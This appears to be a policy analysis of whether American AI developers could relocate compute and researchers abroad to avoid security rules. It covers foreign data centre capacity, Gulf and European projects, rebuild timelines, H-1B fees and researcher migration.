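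Growth in computing power seems to be slowing, which would make the existing stock of chips matter for longer. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. Europe 2031 projects that growth in the world's total capacity, measured in gigawatts, will fall to a factor of about 1.25 a year by 2031. At that rate, if no one retired any chips, the existing stock would still make up 64 per cent of the total two years later. A government that fears a gradual departure therefore has more reason to worry about the next two or three years than about the 2030s.

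Most new AI data centres so far are in the United States. Xie and colleagues identified 13.8 GW of AI data centre capacity worldwide in 2024, 67 per cent of it in the United States. Based on published expansion plans, they expect 48.5 GW by 2030, with 73 per cent in the United States. Europe 2031 forecasts a far larger total, about 370 GW by 2031, because it starts from how many chips the industry could make rather than from sites that companies have disclosed. But it gives the United States a similar share, a little under 70 per cent.

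Europe 2031 also describes a scenario in which Europe tries much harder and triples its share, from 5 to 15 per cent. The American share would fall by only about 9 percentage points, and most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031 even if Europe had decided to build it in 2026. The forecast comes from people who want Europe to build more, so it is probably not too pessimistic.

### Foreign sites, built and announced

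Announcements make foreign alternatives look much bigger than they are, so the table separates existing capacity from capacity that companies or governments have only planned. The figures come mainly from Xie and colleagues and Europe 2031, which use different counting methods, so they allow only rough comparisons.

| Host | Built | Planned or announced |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.2 GW (2024) | 35.3 GW by 2030 |
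| United Arab Emirates | 0.2 GW, not yet running (December 2026) | 5 GW at one project |
| Saudi Arabia | No comparable figure | 3.5 GW in three projects |
| Nordic countries | Most of Europe's roughly 2 GW (end of 2026) | About 1.9 GW in Norway by 2031 |
| France | A small part of the same 2 GW | About 7.8 GW by 2031 |
| Britain | Less than 0.1 GW (2024) | 1.4 GW by 2030 |
| Canada | Roughly 0.1 GW (2024) | 3.6 GW in two projects |
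| India | No comparable figure | 5 GW in three projects |

The Nordic countries are the most proven choice for a developer that wants to move soon. They have cool weather, cheap hydropower and working AI data centres, and Google plans to spend billions more in Finland. But their combined capacity at the end of 2026 is about what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

France has the largest plans in Europe and good reason to expect them to succeed, since its nuclear plants often produce more electricity than the country uses. One of its biggest projects is a 1.4 GW campus near Paris, which the Emirati fund MGX, the chipmaker Nvidia, the French developer Mistral and a French state bank announced in May 2025. They aimed to open the first part in 2028. A developer that wanted to leave the United States in 2027 would have little to rent in France.

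Britain has many AI researchers but some of the most expensive industrial electricity in the rich world. Canada has cheap power and is close to American staff and customers, but its two largest projects are still only planned. Google said in October 2025 that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on a site in Visakhapatnam, India. An American company would own that site, so a developer renting computing power there would still be within the US government's reach.

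Xie and colleagues give a reason to doubt the right-hand column. After discounting planned projects for the chance that they won't be finished, they expect Britain to be the third largest host in 2030, with 1.4 GW, behind the United States and China and ahead of the Emirates and France. Their method probably misses some sites because it relies on public evidence. Even so, a friendly country would need several times the capacity they expect before it could host a whole frontier developer.

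*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and concludes that only a handful of states could train such models at the leaders' pace. A developer that relocated would bring its host the money and skilled staff that most states lack, but not the power stations needed to train its models.

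### The Gulf after the Iran war

The biggest project in the table is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. It includes Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. The Gulf offers gas, land, state money and governments that can approve sites quickly. Power is still a constraint, because at full size the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

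The first stage is a little late. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) quotes a promise that the first 200 megawatts would be ready by September 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that in December workers had finished the two buildings and were beginning to test their systems. A delay of a few months is normal for such a project, but it means the largest foreign alternative to American data centres was not yet running any models.

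The war with Iran in 2026 disrupted the plan further. Iran had named the campus as a target, and six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the Emirates were rethinking where and how to build it (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The new design replaces one ten-square-mile site with smaller, hardened sites spread across a wider area (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026).

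Dispersing the chips protects them but makes them less useful for large training runs, though they could still run models for users. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the worldwide build-out, though it could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The war also gives American developers reason to weigh the risk that a rule in Washington delays a training run by months against the risk that a missile destroys the data centre where it happens.

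### American opposition to data centres

Local voters may do more to push compute out of the United States than security rules have so far. They backed limits on data centres in nearly every ballot measure that Ballotpedia counted through November 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes local opposition to OpenAI's largest building programme, which has seven American sites. Lordstown, Ohio, home to one of them, has banned any future data centres, and residents have opposed another site in Michigan. OpenAI also pulled out of an expansion in Abilene, Texas, so even a project under way can change.

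When a town refuses a data center, the developer usually goes to another town. The United States has thousands of counties, and some still want the tax revenue. Xie and colleagues expect Texas alone to have 12.1 GW by 2030, more than eight times as much as Britain. Local opposition would push computing power abroad only if it spread to most of the places with land and power, or if states adopted bans.

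Data centres face local opposition in other countries too. In 2022 Meta gave up plans for a huge one in the Dutch town of Zeewolde after residents resisted, and the Dutch government temporarily stopped most new data centres of that size. Small, densely populated countries have fewer alternative sites than the United States. The Gulf states are the exception, since residents there have little power to stop a project the government wants.

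### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid neighbours and power grids by putting chips on solar-powered satellites. The start-up Starcloud launched one carrying a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites. Nobody has built a full training cluster in orbit, which would need enormous radiators and fast links between satellites.

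Moving its computers into orbit would not put a developer beyond American law either. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. A developer could ask another country to launch and register its satellites, but it would first have to export American chips to that country.

### How long rebuilding would take

Suppose OpenAI had to rebuild all its computing capacity in the Emirates, and its partners gave it the entire campus. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported in October that G42 expected to finish the 1 GW cluster in three years, or around October 2028. With 0.2 GW built by December 2026, the remaining 0.8 GW would be added over the next 22 months, at about 0.44 GW a year.

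OpenAI used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. At the planned pace, the campus would match that in late 2030, after about 3.9 years ((1.9 − 0.2) ÷ 0.44). But OpenAI has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026.

| Compute to rebuild | At 0.44 GW a year | At twice that pace |
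|---|---|---|
| 1.9 GW (OpenAI at the end of 2025) | About 4 years | About 2 years |
| 5 GW (low forecast for the end of 2026) | About 11 years | About 5.5 years |
| 2.5 GW (half of that forecast) | About 5 years | About 2.5 years |

The last row is for a developer that moves only research and training. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve users. If a rule covered only training, the half that served users could stay in the United States.

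Two things could make the move faster than the table suggests. The forecasts for 2026 imply that computing power per watt improves by very roughly 40 per cent a year, so a site with chips two years newer could do the same work with about half the electricity. A government could also build several large sites at once. If it matched American construction speeds and had the chips and power available, the move might take two to four years.

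The developer might instead try to rent existing compute abroad. By the customs estimate, about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute is outside both the United States and China. The industry had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so that share would be about 3.6 million. OpenAI was using 1.7 million. To rent that many in these other countries, it would have had to take over nearly half of their combined AI compute, most of which already had customers.

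Even two years without growth would set a developer back. OpenAI has forecast that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and its rivals are expanding too. A developer that spent those years rebuilding 5 GW would end up with less than half of what it had planned to have. It would do much better to keep its American sites running while it built abroad, but it would need the US government's permission.

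### Whether better algorithms make moving easier

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language model performance was halving about every eight months, and some later estimates give a shorter halving time. If the eight-month rate continued, work that needs 5 GW today would need about 0.6 GW in two years, which several of the countries in the table could supply.

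Better algorithms do not help a developer that leaves the United States stay at the frontier, because its American rivals would apply the same improvements to much larger clusters. Compute per developer has gone up during years of rapid progress in algorithms. A company that moved and had a tenth of its rivals' compute would need to be about ten times as efficient, and to keep that lead while other researchers tried to copy its methods.

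Security rules differ because many of the harms they address depend on a fixed level of ability. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon stays dangerous after better models appear. The shortage of computing power abroad could keep an American developer from training the world's best model in Norway in 2027, but it would do much less to stop someone from training a model there in 2029 that is as capable as today's best American model.

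A developer could avoid some rules by moving less than half its compute. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training runs of the models it released. If a law regulated only final training runs, a developer could keep its experiments in the United States and rent a much smaller cluster abroad for the final run. A law that also covered experiments would be harder to escape, because the developer would have to move the machines its researchers use every day.

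## How far researchers tie developers to the United States

Few AI researchers have left the United States so far, even though they seem to be the part of an AI developer most likely to leave. They can resign and move abroad within days, while export controls can stop a shipment of chips. The clearer change is that the country attracts far fewer newcomers than it did.

### Where AI researchers come from and where they work

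The best-known figures on researchers' origins come from MacroPolo, a research group that belonged to the Paulson Institute. It traced the careers of people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, 47 per cent of them had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. The share working in the United States had been 59 per cent in 2019, so it was falling years before Washington used security rules against an AI developer.

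At American institutions, slightly more researchers had first degrees from China than from the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these researchers have since become American citizens.

Many foreign researchers came to the United States as students and stayed. Of the foreign students who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2015, 77 per cent still lived in the country in 2017, according to a Georgetown University study. Among those from China, the figure was about 90 per cent.

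Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has newer figures on where people work, though these figures exclude China. It counts leading "authors and inventors", identified from papers, software and models. The table shows its monthly migration averages as yearly totals.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | Arrivals minus departures, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | +312 |
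| India | 50,460 | About 3.5 | −203 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 | −29 |
| Britain | 34,370 | 50 | +62 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76 | −85 |
| France | 18,820 | 27 | +1 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110 | +3 |

The United States still gained more of these people than it lost, but the net gain was tiny, at less than a twelfth of its 2022 peak of about 3,900 a year. Stanford HAI says the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. Its chart shows only arrivals minus departures, so readers cannot check how much of the change comes from people leaving.

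Boston Consulting Group's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) finds that the United States widened its lead as a destination for skilled workers in general between 2024 and 2025, while Canada dropped out of the top three.

### Why specialists cluster

Companies tend to keep research near their headquarters even when they spread their factories around the world. Glennon (2019), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, attributes this partly to tacit knowledge, which people pass on best in person. In AI, this includes knowing why a training run went wrong, or which promising ideas a team tried and dropped. Little of this reaches the public. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code. Often people can learn how a frontier model works only by joining the team that built it.

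A cluster also makes it easy to change jobs. A researcher can leave OpenAI for Anthropic without moving house, and California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. In a city with only one frontier laboratory, a researcher who wants to join another may have to move their family.

Pay in company shares ties researchers to an employer more than to a country. Staff usually earn the shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they resign. If a developer moved to Toronto, its researchers would have to follow it to keep earning theirs, which could help a company that wanted to move. The tie weakens once staff can sell their shares. OpenAI let current and former employees sell $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and Anthropic's shares now trade publicly.

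Compute is harder to find outside the United States. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer for AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 300 times as many at the end of 2025. Only a few employers can let researchers test ideas at that scale, though one of them, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

### What pulls researchers abroad

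Immigration status can weaken a researcher's ties to the United States. A foreigner on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, usually has 60 days to find another employer after losing a job. Indian citizens can wait decades for permanent residence, but a family that has already waited eight years has a strong reason to keep its place in the queue. Marriage, children's schools and ageing parents can be reasons to stay or to leave.

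American developers' foreign offices make moving abroad much less risky for researchers, who can keep the same employer, colleagues and shares. But these offices can also lose key researchers quickly. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind to open an office in Zurich, and about six months later Meta hired all three.

Governments have tried to attract researchers with visas and grants. In 2023 Canada offered 10,000 work permits to people with American H-1B visas and received enough applications to fill them within two days. In 2025 it announced C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad. The European Union set aside €500 million and Britain £54 million for similar efforts. China introduced a visa that young scientists can get without a job offer.

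These sums are small by the standards of frontier AI. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a single Apple engineer more than $200 million over several years, roughly three times the British fund. Grants are more likely to attract university scientists, and interest among them has grown. AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Signal a Talent Exodus*, citing the journal *Nature*, reports that 169 researchers in the United States applied for early-career grants from the European Research Council in its 2026 round, up from 60 in the 2024 round. These figures cover every science, and many applicants may never move.

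### What companies did when they could not get visas

Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, has the best evidence on what American companies do when a rule stops them from hiring foreigners in the United States. In theory, a company that cannot bring over an engineer from Bangalore might hire that engineer in Bangalore. But immigrants also help companies set up offices in their home countries, so a company with fewer immigrants might expand abroad less.

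Glennon matched visa applications with confidential government data on 2,263 American multinationals. In fiscal year 2004, the yearly limit on new H-1B visas for private companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000. The old limit had not been reached in the previous few years, so few companies had expected a shortage. Glennon compared companies that had sought many H-1B workers relative to their size in 2001 with companies that had sought none. The two groups' foreign workforces had grown at similar rates before the change, but afterwards the heavy users increased their foreign employment by 27 per cent more than the others.

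Another event, such as the aftermath of the dot-com crash, might have affected the heavy users in 2004, so Glennon also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008. Applications reached the limit within days, and a computer chose at random which ones the government would process. Companies that lost more of their applications in the lotteries later expanded more abroad. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), losing visas equal to 1 per cent of a company's workforce raised the growth rate of its foreign offices by 12 to 16 per cent.

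Most of the growth was in Canada, India and China. India and China had the engineers, while Canada was close to American headquarters and let in skilled immigrants from other countries more easily. Companies that did a lot of research responded more strongly than average. Heavy users of the visas were also about 6 per cent more likely than non-users to start research in a country where they had done none.

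The foreign jobs replaced only some of the lost hires. In a later version of the paper, Glennon (2020) estimates that the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa the government refused, and that the most international companies hired 0.9. At those rates, an AI developer that a rule stopped from hiring 500 foreigners in California would hire between 200 and 450 more people abroad. A developer with research offices in London and Zurich would probably hire closer to 450.

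A start-up without a foreign office does not have this option. Glennon told the Senate Budget Committee that start-ups are more likely to fail when they cannot hire immigrants.

The study counts jobs rather than following people, so it cannot show whether the engineer who lost the lottery got the job in Vancouver. The companies also kept their headquarters in the United States, so the displacement took place within American companies. Averaged across all countries, the share of their staff abroad did not clearly change, although Canada, India and China gained a larger share.

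### The $100,000 visa fee

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they brought from abroad. The fee largely missed the people frontier developers hire, because it exempted anyone already in the country with a valid visa. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee* (2026), a simulation based on applications for 2024, estimates that the fee applied to 60 per cent of them, but to only 16 per cent of those for Chinese citizens and 6.5 per cent of those for former foreign students.

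Where the fee did apply, few employers paid it. Petitions subject to the fee fell by about 87 per cent, according to *DHS Is Adding Another $100K Tax on H‑1B Visas* (Bier, 2026). Bier works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the fee. The simulation had employers paying in 30 to 56 per cent of cases, which now looks too high, though some employers may have been waiting for the courts to rule.

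A sharp fall in those petitions need not mean fewer H-1B workers overall. In *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*, Borjas (2026) predicted that a fee of this size would have little effect on the total, partly because employers could afford it. By his estimate, they pay H-1B workers about 16 per cent less than comparable Americans. The economists He and Ozimek estimated a gap only a third as large. Even if Borjas's wage figure is wrong, his prediction could still be right, because applicants far outnumber the 85,000 visas now available. People already in the country could take the visas that employers no longer seek for people abroad.

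A federal judge struck down the $100,000 H-1B visa fee on 8 June 2026 as a tax that Congress had never authorised, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump still extended the order until September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026).

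In August the Department of Homeland Security had proposed a second fee on a different legal basis. The proposal, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the yearly limit, including those for people already in the United States. A petition for a student finishing an AI doctorate at Stanford, for example, would no longer be exempt.

The proposed fee comes to about $17,000 a year over the six years an H-1B can last. A frontier developer could pay that for a researcher who earns $1 million, but a start-up would find it harder. The worker could also leave soon after the employer paid. Bier notes that H-1B workers have changed jobs 1.1 million times in twenty years, and a new employer does not owe the fee.

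It is not yet clear whether the first fee moved jobs abroad. After the limit fell in 2004, Glennon found extra growth in foreign offices as early as 2005, and the effect got larger in later years.

### Nationality limits and clearances

A company that cannot get a visa for a researcher can still employ that person abroad, but some security rules limit that option. If an export control barred a Chinese engineer in San Francisco from seeing a model's code, moving the engineer to Vancouver generally would not help, because the control would apply there too. The June 2026 directive covered Anthropic's foreign staff inside and outside the United States. Under a rule like that, a developer's foreign offices could take on only work that the rule did not cover, and the excluded researchers might join foreign competitors.

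Past restrictions on nuclear and rocket research are a warning, because scientists they shut out of American work later developed weapons for other countries. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, but in 1946 Congress cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries. Britain started its own programme, led partly by people who had worked at Los Alamos, and tested a bomb in 1952. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected he was a communist. The government kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China, where he led missile development.

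In both cases, governments were willing to pay for a rival programme. An excluded AI researcher would need a foreign employer with enough compute, and China has several.

A clearance requirement would shut out more people than current export controls do. Permanent residents are exempt from the deemed export rule, but normally only citizens can get an American security clearance. Even for citizens, a top-secret clearance took around eight months on average in early 2025, and a researcher with offers from two developers might well choose the one where they could start sooner.

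Suspicion can also lead scientists to leave even when no rule excludes them. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against university scientists, several of whom were later cleared. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, Xie and colleagues (2023) found that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. A separate Stanford study found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75 per cent after the campaign began, and that about two thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better-paid jobs in China probably explain some of the rise. The rise is still the strongest sign that security enforcement can make researchers emigrate, and AI developers employ many people from the same group.

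### Compartments and limits on publishing

In compartmented work, staff learn only what they need for their own task. The army wanted to run Los Alamos this way in 1943, with the scientists in uniform. Several physicists Robert Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected, and Robert Bacher joined on the condition that he would resign the day the laboratory became military. The army let the scientists remain civilians, and Oppenheimer held weekly meetings where they could discuss one another's work. The government got its recruits by relaxing the rules inside the laboratory while keeping strict secrecy towards outsiders.

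Limits on publishing deter some researchers, but higher pay can make up for them. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers each young biologist received and found that employers that let them publish offered roughly a quarter less pay. Apple kept its AI research secret until late 2016, when it began to publish, and many observers thought it did so to attract researchers.

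Frontier developers have since become secretive for commercial reasons, and they still recruit easily. A legal limit on publishing their methods would therefore change little for their current staff. It could matter more to university researchers, whose careers depend on publishing, if it covered them too.

The experience of cryptographers suggests that secrecy is often a smaller problem than pay. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, employs many mathematicians who can publish little of their work. The Washington Post reported in 2018 that about 5.6 per cent of its scientists, engineers and mathematicians were leaving each year, as were 8 or 9 per cent of some hacking specialists. Former staff complained about pay and a disruptive reorganisation, and many went to American companies.

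### Changing employer or leaving the country

When a researcher resigns, the government cares whether they stay in the United States, though the developer they leave may not. A vetting rule that covers every American frontier developer is harder for companies to avoid than a narrower one, but it gives researchers more reason to emigrate. If vetting applied only to companies that sell AI to the Pentagon, a researcher who disliked it could move to an American developer without a Pentagon contract, and the United States would lose nobody. If it applied to every American frontier developer, the same researcher would have to accept it, leave frontier work or go abroad.

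Most established Chinese researchers have stayed in the United States even as its relations with China worsened. Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, though many had probably changed employer. The study covers people who had already built careers in the United States, so it provides little evidence about where students will choose to start theirs.

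Researchers who do leave an American employer's foreign office can have a large effect. Mistral's three founders left Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023 to start the company in Paris. They were French and already worked there, so none of them emigrated. An American developer that responds to a security rule by hiring in London or Zurich may also train people who later found competing companies.

China's developers may depend less on emigrants than they once did. Zegart and Johnston (2025), of the Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Stricter American vetting would not have stopped most of the team from doing this work, and looser visa rules might not have attracted them to the United States.
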